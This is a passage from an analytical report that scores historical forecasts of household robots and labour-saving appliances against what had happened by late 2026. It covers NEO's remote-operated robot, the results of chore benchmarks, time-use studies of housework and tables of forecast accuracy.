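| Woller, 1985: they wash windows by 1995 | Window-cleaning robots on sale by 2013 | Late (at most 2.8) | Different |
| Woller, 1985: they make beds by 1995 | Robots make beds in trials | Not yet (at least 4.1) | None |
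| *Los Angeles Times Magazine*, 1988: household robot does chores in 2013 | First robots on offer in 2026 | Late at best (at least 1.52) | As forecast, at best |
| Moravec, 1999: robots do a range of simple chores by 2010 | First robots on offer in 2026 | Late at best (at least 2.45) | As forecast, at best |

Woller's forecast gets a better mark for floors than Fredkin's because he allowed more time and was writing ten years later. Fredkin started with a robot for "surface care", while Woller described one personal robot for all three jobs. People ended up buying separate machines for those jobs.

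Fredkin was most accurate about the order in which robots would become able to do the jobs. He put floors first, thought making beds "isn't that hard", and said that setting the table and washing the dishes would be hard. Robots have been cleaning floors since 2001, have recently begun making beds in unfamiliar homes, and still have great trouble with dishes.

Moravec based his dates on the growth of computing power, the kind of measurable trend that Albright recommends to forecasters. Falling computing costs helped him predict the hardware well, but not the chores that robots would be able to do. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. NEO, a household robot described below, contains a chip that can perform more than ten times as many simple operations a second. These operations are less precise than the ones Moravec counted, so the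 comparison is rough, but by his reckoning a robot with that much computing power should be able to do far more than vacuum and dust.

### NEO and the human operator

NEO is the household robot closest to reaching the general public. The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, with a refundable $200 deposit. According to Computerra's *Гуманоид NEO* (2026), the robot is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms, and runs for four hours on a charge. Cables pull its joints like tendons, and it wears a machine-washable knitted suit. Its purchase price is about an eighth of Fredkin's first figure after inflation, and about a third of the one he hoped to reach eventually.

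When orders opened, 1X promised that the first robots would reach homes in 2026. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company's factory in Hayward, California, has started full production and that private deliveries should begin by the end of the year. Rentals are due to follow, and sales outside the United States are planned from 2027. Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November. It described 1X employees at home using only the robot's head, a factory reject, to choose films on the television. With less than a month of 2026 left, there is no confirmed delivery to a paying household, so the number in customers' homes is probably zero or very small.

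NEO is meant to open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day, according to The Robot Report. If it cannot do a chore, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely. The employee sees through the robot's cameras and does the work with its hands, and 1X uses the recording to train the software. Owners can declare rooms off limits and have people's faces blurred, and a ring on the robot's head lights up when an employee is connected.

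Nobody outside 1X knows what share of the work operators will do. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous. Early demonstrations suggest that the share will be large. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it as it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and brought water from the refrigerator, according to Computerra. In another demonstration, for the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, the robot failed to pick something up off the floor and had trouble keeping its balance. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that operators will do a significant part of the work at first.

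That openness is the main difference from Whirlpool's Miracle Kitchen, where the operator sat behind a two-way mirror. But teleoperation has the same economic limit in both cases, because the operator has to be paid. If an operator cost $20 an hour, the monthly rent would buy about 25 hours, or less than an hour a day, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. 1X therefore needs the software to take over fairly quickly, and the first customers are partly paying to train it.

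### The rivals

NEO's main competitors are further from going on sale or are not yet aimed at homes. Sunday, a Californian company, says that its robot Memo needs no teleoperation in the home. Instead, its trainers do chores wearing a glove that records their hand movements. eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* describes Memo moving dishes from a table to a dishwasher, a sequence of dozens of actions. In November 2025 Sunday said it would choose 50 households to test the robot a year later (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In March, when it announced $165 million of new investment, Sunday (2026) said the trial would start in the autumn, while the date on its website is "late 2026". Even if every robot has arrived, they went to families who applied to take part in a test, not to customers buying a finished product.

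Figure, another Californian company, has shown its humanoids doing the widest range of chores but does not sell them to households. Tesla has begun making its first production-quality Optimus robots, though Elon Musk concedes that their AI is unfinished, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news. The digest also reports that a New York start-up, Tuesday Labs, is taking $200 deposits on a two-legged robot called Voxel. The robot is projected to cost $20,000 and to be delivered in 2028 or later, and its hardware still needs a major redesign.

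Factories make humanoid robots in quantity, but very few of the robots do housework. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues driving most of the recent growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robotic hands. He estimated that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, at most a few thousand were working, and that people had bought most of the rest for entertainment. The number of humanoids shipped each year is therefore a poor measure of how much housework they do.

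### Tests on chores

Companies choose what to show in their films, so tests with a fixed list of tasks are better evidence of what robots can do. The largest is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which takes place in simulated houses. The 2026 edition had 100 household tasks, twice as many as the year before, in seven houses. Entrants trained their systems on 200 human demonstrations of each task, which lasted about six minutes on average. The robot had to do each task using only its own cameras and sensors, within one and a half times the average human time. The judges ran each task 20 times with arrangements entrants had not seen.

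He, Ye and colleagues took second place with a system, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), that fully completed 41.2% of the 2,000 attempts. It scored 0.615 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks, compared with 0.260 for the 2025 winner. The two editions used different tasks, but the newer one had more of them and allowed less time, so most of the gain is probably real. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics report a 45.4% success rate on the public version of the same 100 tasks in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). Their system succeeded at least once on 88 of the tasks.

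General-purpose AI can also do some of this work. He and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using prepared notes on the tasks. It completed 37% of the tasks with one attempt at each, but preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task.

BEHAVIOR is limited as evidence about homes because simulated plates do not behave exactly like real ones and every system had seen demonstrations of the tasks it faced. Figure's test in September 2026 addressed both limits, though only for tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The robots had practised these jobs, but not in the 30 real homes where they were tested. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they finished the whole job in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model trained without Figure's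 large collection of recordings of human behaviour.

The comparison helps to explain why Figure is spending so much on recordings. It is paying people a billion dollars over a year to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*. Physical Intelligence, which makes robot software, found something similar when it removed parts of its training data. In unfamiliar settings, its model followed instructions 94% of the time when trained on all its data, but 33% of the time when trained without recordings from robots in many other places.

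Results also vary widely from one chore to the next. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports 30 attempts at each task by a system in simulated kitchens. The robot moved an object from the sink to the counter 29 times, loaded a dishwasher 7 times, turned off the stove 4 times and never fetched toasted bread. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated robots on six household jobs. They judged folding laundry and tidying a bedroom closest to real use. They found "significant limits" even in the laboratory for cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish and watering plants, and judged cooking furthest from real use.

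Commercial laundry shows what robots can do when every item is nearly the same. A machine from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, 99.4% of them correctly. Physical Intelligence's robots, handling ordinary clothes, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. NEO has reached that price, but no robot has yet shown that reliability across a range of chores.

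### Why clearing a table is hard

A person clears a table while thinking about something else. For a robot, moving each item from the table to the dishwasher involves a chain of separate problems:

1. It has to find the item and decide what to do with it. A half-full glass, an empty one and a vase may look much alike, and someone may still be eating.
2. It has to drive or walk to a position from which its arm can reach the item without knocking over another. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.
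3. It has to close its hand in the right place with enough force to hold the item and not enough to break it. A greasy plate, a fork lying flat and a wine glass each need a different grip.
4. It has to check that the grip is secure. A camera may show a cup between the fingers even though the cup will slip as soon as the arm rises.
5. It has to carry the item without spilling, open the dishwasher if it is shut, and find a free space in a rack that is fuller each time.
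6. It has to put the item down facing the right way. A plate gripped by the wrong edge may be perfectly secure and still not fit into the slot.
7. It has to remember what it has done. The table can look the same before and after a trip to the dishwasher, so the current picture alone may not show what to do next.

The steps of a chore depend on one another, so good results on single movements do not guarantee a finished chore. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot that drops an object and picks it up again, but at an angle that makes the next step impossible.

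Small failure rates also compound. If a robot moves each of 20 items on a table correctly 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it has a 36% chance of clearing the table without a mistake. To clear the whole table nine times out of ten, it would have to move each item correctly 99.5% of the time.

Recovery from mistakes affects this calculation more than anything else. If the same robot noticed every failure and could try once more with the same chance of success, it would move 99.75% of the items correctly, and its chance of clearing the table would rise to 95%. It could not retry after breaking a glass, however. The Shanghai team tested recovery with a real robot making filter coffee. After a failure at one of the steps with the filter, the robot succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts when it just tried again. With an added component that used the history of the failed attempt to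 adjust the next one, it succeeded in 94. Gains on that scale may be the best reason to expect household robots to improve quickly, although the team worked on only two steps of one recipe.

### Whether the forecast has come true

As of December 2026, nobody sells a general-purpose household robot that can reliably do many different chores by itself in an ordinary home. Laboratory robots can do some chores, but they succeed about half the time in unfamiliar homes.

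A looser definition would count a robot that does many chores under a person's remote control. By that standard, once the first customers receive NEO, which 1X has promised will happen by the end of this month, it will fulfil the forecast that such a robot would exist. The "late at best" marks for Thring, Moravec and the *Los Angeles Times Magazine* all rest on this definition. It is generous, because none of them described a servant with a human operator, and an operator who folds a sweater through NEO is still doing the work.

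1X has taken orders but could still miss its delivery date. If it does, the earliest possible year of arrival moves to 2027, and Thring's minimum ratio rises from 6.0 to 6.1 while Moravec's rises from 2.45 to 2.55. Neither change would affect a mark. Only the mark for form could still change. If the robots learn to do the work without their operators, Thring and Moravec will have been right about the kind of machine and wrong only about the date.

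RAND's forecast of "widespread" robot services is far from coming true, judged by how many homes have them. Half of American homes is more than 60 million households, and the robots shipped worldwide this year, for all purposes, would supply fewer than one in a thousand of those households.

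## The forecast that machines would end housework

Household robots are still rare, but most American homes have had electric appliances for generations. Forecasters expected these appliances alone to free much of housewives' time. Evidence on whether the appliances did so comes from time-use studies, in which people record what they do and for how long.

### Promises of free time

Thomas Edison, whose companies had brought electric light to American cities, made an early version of this forecast in *The Woman of the Future* (1912), an interview with *Good Housekeeping*. He predicted that the housewife would give her home less attention "because the home will need less". She would be a "domestic engineer" with electricity at her service, and much of women's energy would be free for other uses. The passage, reprinted in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future*, gives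 no year for these changes.

The promises grew after the war, and in 1959 the publicity caption for Whirlpool's kitchen described household chores disappearing altogether. According to Atkinson (2016), in *At the push of a button*, popular culture from the 1950s to the 1970s was full of computerised societies where people worked three hours a day, three days a week. In 1967 Herman Kahn warned that Americans' leisure could be "catastrophic" by 2000. The N.Z. Press Association reported his explanation: "the American with leisure is a man at loose ends". Kahn thought Americans would need a generation longer than Europeans to get used to leisure.

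### Fifty years of housewives' diaries

In the 1920s the economist Hildegarde Kneeland and her colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture persuaded more than 2,000 homemakers to record how they spent a typical week. Most were middle-class women on farms and in villages, and a smaller number came from towns and cities. They averaged slightly over 51 hours of homemaking a week, and a third did more than 56. Kneeland commented, in the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*, "If this be part-time work, what, one may ask, would be full-time?"

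In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared the department's published tables with surveys from the 1960s. Full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, although electricity, running water and the washing machine had reached most homes in between. Women with jobs did about 26 hours, less than their mothers and grandmothers had done.

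Vanek's result is weaker than it looks, because the two groups of housewives were different. Housewives of the 1960s were the women who had not taken jobs, and they probably included more mothers of small children, whose workload was heaviest. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) also compared the original diaries, many of which had turned up in the National Archives, with modern ones. They found two clear, opposite trends and rejected Vanek's conclusion. Total hours can stay steady while some kinds of work shrink and others grow.

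### Cowan's explanation

Ruth Schwartz Cowan, writing in *Invention & Technology*, accepts that the total time spent on housework hardly changed, and attributes this partly to the loss of servants as the machines arrived. In 1910 the United States had about 1.85 million household servants for 20.3 million households, or one for every 11. By 1920 it had about 1.41 million for 24.4 million households, or one for every 17, and immigration laws cut the supply further during the 1920s. In comfortable families, the wife used the vacuum cleaner to do work a maid had done, so those hours appeared in her diary for the first time.

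In poorer families, which had no maids, the machines raised standards of cleanliness. People had once carried rugs outside and beaten them twice a year, but now they vacuumed weekly, in larger homes with more carpet. In the 1960s, synthetic fabrics that needed no ironing added to the wash because families stopped sending those clothes to the dry cleaner. By the 1980s, Cowan estimates, the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had.

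The car also brought work back into the household. Grocers, bakers and icemen had delivered to the door, and doctors had made house calls. Once housewives could drive, these businesses began leaving the transport to their customers, especially during the Depression. Cowan quotes an expert's 1974 estimate that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. If a working day is eight hours, subtracting this time from Vanek's totals leaves about 50 hours a week for other housework in the 1920s and 47 in the 1960s, so the work inside the house had begun to shrink.

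Cowan also thinks the appliances mattered, though mainly by making the work less exhausting. A woman who no longer scrubbed sheets by hand could hold a job without ruining her health. Cowan gives as much weight to vaccines and antibiotics, which people seldom count as household technology. Before them, a child with pneumonia might need six months in bed, and a mother who worked full-time could put a sick child's life at risk.

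### Women's hours and men's hours

Cowan and Vanek mostly described housewives. Ramey combined early studies of particular groups with later national surveys to cover the whole population. She estimated that women of prime working age did about six hours less home production a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men of the same ages did 13 hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. The average for everyone, including children, rose slightly, probably because children, who do little housework, became a smaller share of the population.

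Edison's forecast described electricity as the housewife's helper and did not mention her husband. Women's housework fell by about 18 hours a week over the century, but men's rose by nearly three quarters as much. Women did 6.8 times as much housework as men in 1965 and 1.7 times as much in 2012, according to The Society Pages' *interpreting changing household patterns* (2015). Married mothers in 1965 reported 22 times as much cooking, cleaning and laundry as married fathers.

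The latest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). During 2025 interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over and asked how they had spent the previous day. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn. This probably had little effect on the results, which have varied little by season in the past. The table converts the daily averages in the bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population* into hours a week.

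| Activity, 2025 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and washing up | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Cleaning | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Laundry | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Garden, repairs, pets, paperwork and other household activities | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Shopping and services | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Care of people in the household | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| All of the above (rounded) | 26.3 | 17.9 |
| Paid work, including travel | 19.9 | 26.7 |
| Leisure and sports | 33.3 | 39.1 |

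These averages include teenagers and retired people, so they are not directly comparable with the diaries of full-time housewives. Paid and unpaid work together total 46.2 hours for women and 44.6 for men. Women still do almost four times as much laundry as men, even though it is the most mechanized chore.

### How much of the fall the appliances caused

The timing is evidence against machines as the main cause of the fall in women's housework hours. Cowan dates the "industrial revolution in the home" to the years between 1920 and 1960, but two thirds of the fall came after 1965. But microwave ovens and dishwashers spread in those later decades, so the timing does not rule appliances out.

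A more direct test is to compare homes with and without the machines. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, pointed out that earlier researchers on both sides had no data on which households owned which appliances, and had used the passage of time as a proxy for ownership. The 1997 Australian time-use survey collected both diaries and an inventory of each household's appliances. It showed that owning the machines rarely reduced women's unpaid work and was sometimes associated with more of it.

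Jonathan Gershuny replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that comparing households at one date does not show change over time. A family with four children is more likely to buy a tumble dryer than a childless couple, and it will still do more laundry after buying it. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman knew of the problem, but a survey taken at a single date cannot fully remove it. Settling the matter would require diaries from the same families before and after they bought the machine. The Australian data are good evidence that a household cannot count on a new appliance to save time, but they are weak evidence that women would have done as little housework in 1997 with the equipment of 1920.

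Paid work explains part of the change. Cowan reports that 24.8% of married women were in the labour force in 1950 and 50.1% in 1980, and that full-time jobs reduced housework from 50–60 hours a week to about 35. If housewives did 55 hours, the move into jobs would by itself have lowered the average for married women from about 50 hours to 45. The drop was probably smaller, since many of the jobs were part-time. Cowan insists that women took the jobs because they needed the money, and that it is backwards to think they did so because machines had left them with nothing to do.

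*45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* draws on more than 50,000 diary days between 1965 and 2010. Women aged 19 to 64 spent 25.7 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry in 1965 and 13.3 in 2010. The weekly total fell by 16.6 hours among women without jobs and by 6.7 among women with jobs, so employment cannot fully explain the decline.

Smaller families cannot fully explain the fall in women's housework, although small children were the one thing that reliably added hours in the early studies. Gershuny and John Robinson compared British and American time-use diaries from the 1960s to the 1980s, allowing for family size and employment. Women in the 1980s did substantially less housework than women in the same circumstances two decades earlier, and men did a little more.

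Families also began to buy what they had once made or done themselves, such as meals and childcare. Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo (2024), in *Gendered Change*, reconstructed American working hours back to 1870. In their model, this move from home to market, together with the wider shift from manufacturing to services, accounts for about a quarter of the rise in women's market hours since 1950. Few studies have directly tested whether families that hire a cleaner do less housework as a result, and their results conflict.

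Better equipment, prepared food and lower standards probably each reduced the hours spent on housework, and jobs probably gave women a reason to do less of it. Nobody has convincingly divided the 12-hour decline among these causes.

### Right about the washing machine

| Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1912: electricity does the heavy housework | Electric appliances did most of it by about 1960 | No date | As forecast |
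| Edison, 1912: the home needs less of women's time | Prime-age women's hours down by about 18 a week by 2005 | No date | Partly different: men took on more |
| Kahn, 1967: a damaging excess of leisure by 2000 | Only a few more hours of leisure a week | Not yet (at least 1.79) | None |

Edison was more right about the machines than the hours spent on housework suggest. If housewives in the 1980s washed ten times as much as their mothers in roughly the same time, the machines had cut the time per pound of laundry by about nine tenths. His forecast went wrong in assuming that time saved on each load would mean time saved each week, which is true only if the number of loads stays the same and the same person does them. Forecasters seldom questioned either assumption. Atkinson observes that even the cartoon family in *The Jetsons*, with its flying cars and push-button meals, had a father who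 went out to work and a mother who stayed at home. Dorothy Roe of the Associated Press was an exception, as she expected the woman of 2000 to hold a senior job.

Kahn's mistake was similar but concerned the whole economy. American labour productivity rose eightfold during the twentieth century, according to the NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, so Americans could in principle have worked far less and lived as well as their grandparents. Ramey and a colleague estimated that leisure increased by only four or five hours a week per person. People mostly took the gain as higher incomes, and women's paid hours rose as men's fell. Some of Atkinson's futurists had forecast a nine-hour week, but in 2025 full-time employees averaged 8.1 hours on the days they worked.

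Leisure also went to older people, whom Kahn does not seem to have had in mind. Americans aged 35 to 44 have 3.9 hours of leisure a day, while those aged 75 and over have 7.4. About half of all leisure time is spent watching television, so a defender of Kahn could say that his man at loose ends exists, though that man is more often retired than put out of work by a machine.

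## What the forecasts have in common, and where they differ

Edison and Kahn tried to forecast how people would live, but most of the other forecasters described a machine and the task it would do. The table below groups 57 forecasts from the earlier sections by kind of task. "Ratio" means the lead-time ratio. Some forecasts by the same person for the same year share a row. The table omits seven others, such as Kaempffert's $5,000 house, because they have little to do with household work or repeat another row.

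| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Ratio | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANDLING INFORMATION (27) | | | | | |
| Kaempffert: shopping by television and telephone | 1950 | 2000 | 2000 | 1.0 | Different |
| Turing: machine passes for human in conversation | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | 1.5 | As forecast |
| Mauchly: portable computer for everyone | 1962 | 1972 | About 2012 | 5.0 | As forecast |
| RAND: newspapers printed at home | 1964 | 2005 | By 1996 | At most 0.78 | Different |
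| RAND: automatic translators | 1964 | 1972 | By 1997 | At most 4.1 | As forecast |
| RAND: translators with correct grammar | 1964 | 1978 | 2016 | 3.7 | As forecast |
| RAND: machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1964 | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest | At least 2.27 | As forecast |
| Philco-Ford: menus from a kitchen computer | 1967 | 1999 | Before 1999 | At most 1.0 | Different |
| Kahn and Wiener: eight devices for calls, news, video, copying, learning and computing | 1967 | 2000 | All arrived by 2006 | 0.36 to 1.18 | Six as forecast, two different |
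| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | About 1997 | 2026 at the earliest | At least 1.97 | As forecast, at best |
| McCarthy: home terminal for $500–1,000 | 1970 | 1975 | 1977 | At least 1.4 | Different |
| McCarthy: terminals begin to change personal business | 1976 | 1981 | 1979 | 0.6 | As forecast |
| McCarthy: screens, online information, shopping and bill-paying common at home | 1976 | 1996 | 2000 to 2013 | 1.2 to 1.85 | Three as forecast, one different |
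| Apple: assistant keeps a diary and places calls | 1987 | 2011 | 2011 | 1.0 | As forecast |
| Apple: assistant converses | 1987 | 2011 | 2022 | 1.46 | As forecast |
| Apple: assistant's answers need no checking | 1987 | 2011 | Not yet | At least 1.63 | None |
| Kurzweil: "virtual personality" makes most routine purchases | 1999 | 2009 | Not yet | At least 2.7 | None |
| ONE REPEATED PHYSICAL JOB (11) | | | | | |
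| Kaempffert: electronic stove in every home | 1950 | 2000 | About 1986 | 0.72 | As forecast |
| Kaempffert: no washing up by hand | 1950 | 2000 | 1997 | 0.94 | Different |
| Kaempffert: living room cleaned with a hose | 1950 | 2000 | Abandoned | No ratio | None |
| Monsanto: automatic dishwashing | 1957 | 1986 | 1997 | 1.38 | Different |
| RCA: self-propelled floor cleaner | 1959 | About 1964 | 2001 | 8.4 | As forecast |
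| Asimov: simple robots for house and for garden | 1964 | 2014 | 2001; before 2014 | 0.74; at most 1.0 | As forecast |
| Kahn and Wiener: "more mechanized" housekeeping | 1967 | 2000 | About 1986 | 0.58 | As forecast |
| Fredkin: floor-cleaning robot | 1975 | About 1980 | 2001 | 5.2 | As forecast |
| Woller: robot vacuums floors and washes windows | 1985 | 1995 | 2001; by 2013 | 1.6; at most 2.8 | Different |
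| VARIED HANDLING OF OBJECTS (15) | | | | | |
| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet | At least 3.3 | None |
| Asimov: clumsy robot housemaid on exhibit | 1964 | 2014 | 2010 | 0.92 | As forecast |
| Asimov: kitchen unit cooks breakfast to order | 1964 | 2014 | Not yet | At least 1.24 | None |
| RAND: widespread household robots | 1964 | 1988 | Not yet | At least 2.58 | None |
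| Thring: robot for all routine housework | 1966 | 1976 | 2026 at the earliest | At least 6.0 | As forecast, at best |
| Philco-Ford: food store that supplies the oven | 1967 | 1999 | Not yet | At least 1.84 | None |
| Cronkite: automatic chef | 1967 | 2001 | Not yet | At least 1.74 | None |
| Kahn and Wiener: automated housekeeping, robots at home, computer that "runs" the household | 1967 | 2000 | Not yet | At least 1.79 | None |
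| Kahn and Wiener: automated shops | 1967 | 2000 | 2018 at the earliest | At least 1.55 | As forecast, at best |
| Woller: robot makes beds | 1985 | 1995 | Not yet | At least 4.1 | None |
| *Los Angeles Times Magazine*: robot does chores | 1988 | 2013 | 2026 at the earliest | At least 1.52 | As forecast, at best |
| Kurzweil: reliable household robots everywhere | 1999 | 2019 | Not yet | At least 1.35 | None |
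| Moravec: robots do a range of simple chores | 1999 | 2010 | 2026 at the earliest | At least 2.45 | As forecast, at best |
| SOCIAL EFFECT (4) | | | | | |
| Edison: the home needs less of women's time | 1912 | No date | Down by about 18 hours a week by 2005 | No ratio | Partly different |
| Kaempffert: home cooking only a memory | 1950 | 2000 | Not yet | At least 1.52 | None |
| Asimov: people become "machine tenders" | 1964 | 2014 | Not yet | At least 1.24 | None |
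| Kahn: a damaging excess of leisure | 1967 | 2000 | Not yet | At least 1.79 | None |

The totals below count the marks for every forecast except Edison's, which is undated. "Late at best" means people could reasonably dispute whether the forecast has come true.

| Kind of task | Early or on time | Late | Late at best | Not yet or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling information | 15 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
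| One repeated physical job | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Varied handling of objects | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Social effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 21 | 14 | 5 | 16 |

Forecasts about information did best, but eight of the 15 successes come from Kahn and Wiener's list, where most items only had to exist to count as successes. Without that list, 7 of 19 forecasts succeeded. Five of the nine forecasts that came true late needed a machine that could handle ordinary language.

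Machines now do every repeated physical job in the table except hosing down the living room. Four of these forecasts are about the robot vacuum cleaner, which arrived in 2001, yet their ratios range from 0.74 to 8.4. RCA's date was 37 years too early, Fredkin's 21 and Woller's six, while Asimov's was 13 years too late.

Among the forecasts about varied handling, only Asimov's forecast of a clumsy robot housemaid came true on time, and it required only a demonstration. The others missed their dates, which ranged from 1976 to 2019. None of the dated forecasts about social effects has come true.

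These numbers are small, and they overstate the evidence. Only about 20 people or organisations made the forecasts, and at least seven of the 15 about varied handling concern the same machine, the general-purpose household robot. If a reliable one went on sale next year, several marks would change at once.

### Short promises

Short-range forecasts had the worst record. Only 1 of the 11 forecasts that looked ten years ahead or less came true early or on time, compared with 3 of the 15 that looked 11 to 29 years ahead and 17 of the 30 that looked further. The one short-range success was McCarthy's forecast that terminals would begin to change personal business by 1981.

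This pattern comes partly from the scoring rule, which gives long forecasts a wider margin, and nine of the 17 successful long-range forecasts are Kahn and Wiener's. But the forecasters who gave short dates also believed the hard part was over, so they allowed time only for funding and manufacture. Thring thought his robot was technically solvable, Fredkin thought someone could make his almost immediately, and RCA's publicist wrote that the machines already existed.

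### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and grasp without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels difficult because people are not yet very good at it.

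The paradox fits the largest difference in the table, between information and the varied handling of objects. It also fits the order of events, since machines could do household accounts long before they could converse, and could converse before they could clear a table. It fits RAND's IQ machine less well. The paradox implies that intelligence tests are relatively easy for machines, but the panel's date was at least 33 years too early, because a machine has to understand language before it can answer printed questions.

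A rival explanation is that machines have had far more writing to learn from than recordings of hands at work. This would also lead machines to learn conversation before housework, so the table cannot show which explanation is right. If the rival explanation is right, the gap could close sooner, because companies can buy recordings, as Figure is doing.

Moravec's paradox does not predict when a task will be automated. Moravec understood the difficulty of building household robots better than most forecasters, but the date he set for them was still too early. The paradox also does not explain why people kept their wool rugs or took years to trust online banking.

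### The servant, the family and the hidden operator

Forecasters often pictured a machine doing a job the way a maid would, while engineers redesigned the job or moved it out of the house. Woller imagined one robot that vacuumed and washed windows, but people bought a separate machine for each job. A dishwasher uses jets of water instead of hands, and a person still has to load it. Factories, restaurants and warehouse staff now do some of the cooking and shopping.

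But the idea of a robot servant explains few of the errors about the kind of machine. Of the 35 dated forecasts that have clearly come true, 11 did so through a different kind of machine than predicted, and only two of those, both Woller's, involved a robot servant. Seven of the other nine tied an information job to a particular device, such as the television, the facsimile machine, the kitchen console or the rented terminal. General-purpose computers and phones took over all seven jobs. Getting the machine wrong was also not associated with getting the date wrong, since the machine was different for 7 of the 21 early or on-time forecasts and 4 of the 14 late ones.

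Forecasters who expected household tasks to be redesigned also made mistakes. Kaempffert put no robot in his house and trusted chemists to remove the chores. This approach led him to correctly predict the electronic stove, but also to predict that people would clean their houses with a hose. Nobody has yet found a redesign of bed-making or table-clearing that ordinary households want.

The assumption that the family would not change explains the errors about time and leisure, which depended on who did the housework and how much of it they chose to do, but it does not explain why household robots are late. Changes in the family may even have helped the microwave oven forecast come true, since the ovens spread as record numbers of women took jobs. Forecasters who did notice the change could still misjudge it. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, a study of past forecasts by a European Union research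 institute, cites a 1983 article's calculation that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, the labour force participation rate of married American women aged 25 to 44 would reach that of married men, 97.1%, within 15 years, which did not happen.

Hidden operators were used in Whirlpool's kitchen and probably inside Able Mabel. This is relevant to only two forecasts, but those two have the highest ratios in the table. Such displays could make an audience think an unsolved problem had been solved. They probably did not mislead Thring, who knew what his own machine could do, and Fredkin's and Mauchly's forecasts were nearly as wrong without any staged demonstration.

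### Cost and diffusion

Cost and slow adoption explain several of the forecasts marked late, especially those about things that already existed. Dishwashers were on sale when Monsanto opened its house, but they took another 40 years to reach half of homes. The online shopping and bill-paying that McCarthy forecast arrived later than the computers they ran on.

The robot vacuum cleaner may also still be spreading. It has been on sale for 25 years, and 13% of American adults have one. The household microwave oven was in 14% of American homes 25 years after it first went on sale, and in 61% seven years later. The robot may not follow the same path, because microwaves had fallen steeply in price and saved time every day, but low ownership after 25 years does not mean that a product has failed.

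Cost explains much less about why robots still can't reliably handle varied objects. Thring lacked a million pounds, but companies have since spent far more without producing a reliable general-purpose robot.

### What wider studies found

Researchers who have scored larger collections of forecasts report success rates from 3% to 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they chose and scored the forecasts.

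Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Forecasts of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. The table shows the same pattern, but it has only three dated forecasts of effects. Wise also found that general technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and that expertise in the particular subject did not improve it.

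The marketing professor Steven Schnaars was harsher in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, for which he surveyed dozens of press, corporate and think-tank studies. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, he found only about 20% of the forecasts accurate. He thought forecasters fell in love with a technology and did not ask who would buy it or whether its benefits justified its price.

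One of Schnaars's examples is AT&T's picture telephone, described in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from his book. A 1969 study for AT&T forecast that three million would be in use in the United States by 1985. Customers liked the demonstrations but were unwilling to pay for the picture. Schnaars concluded that the benefit was "awesome and amusing but essentially unwanted".

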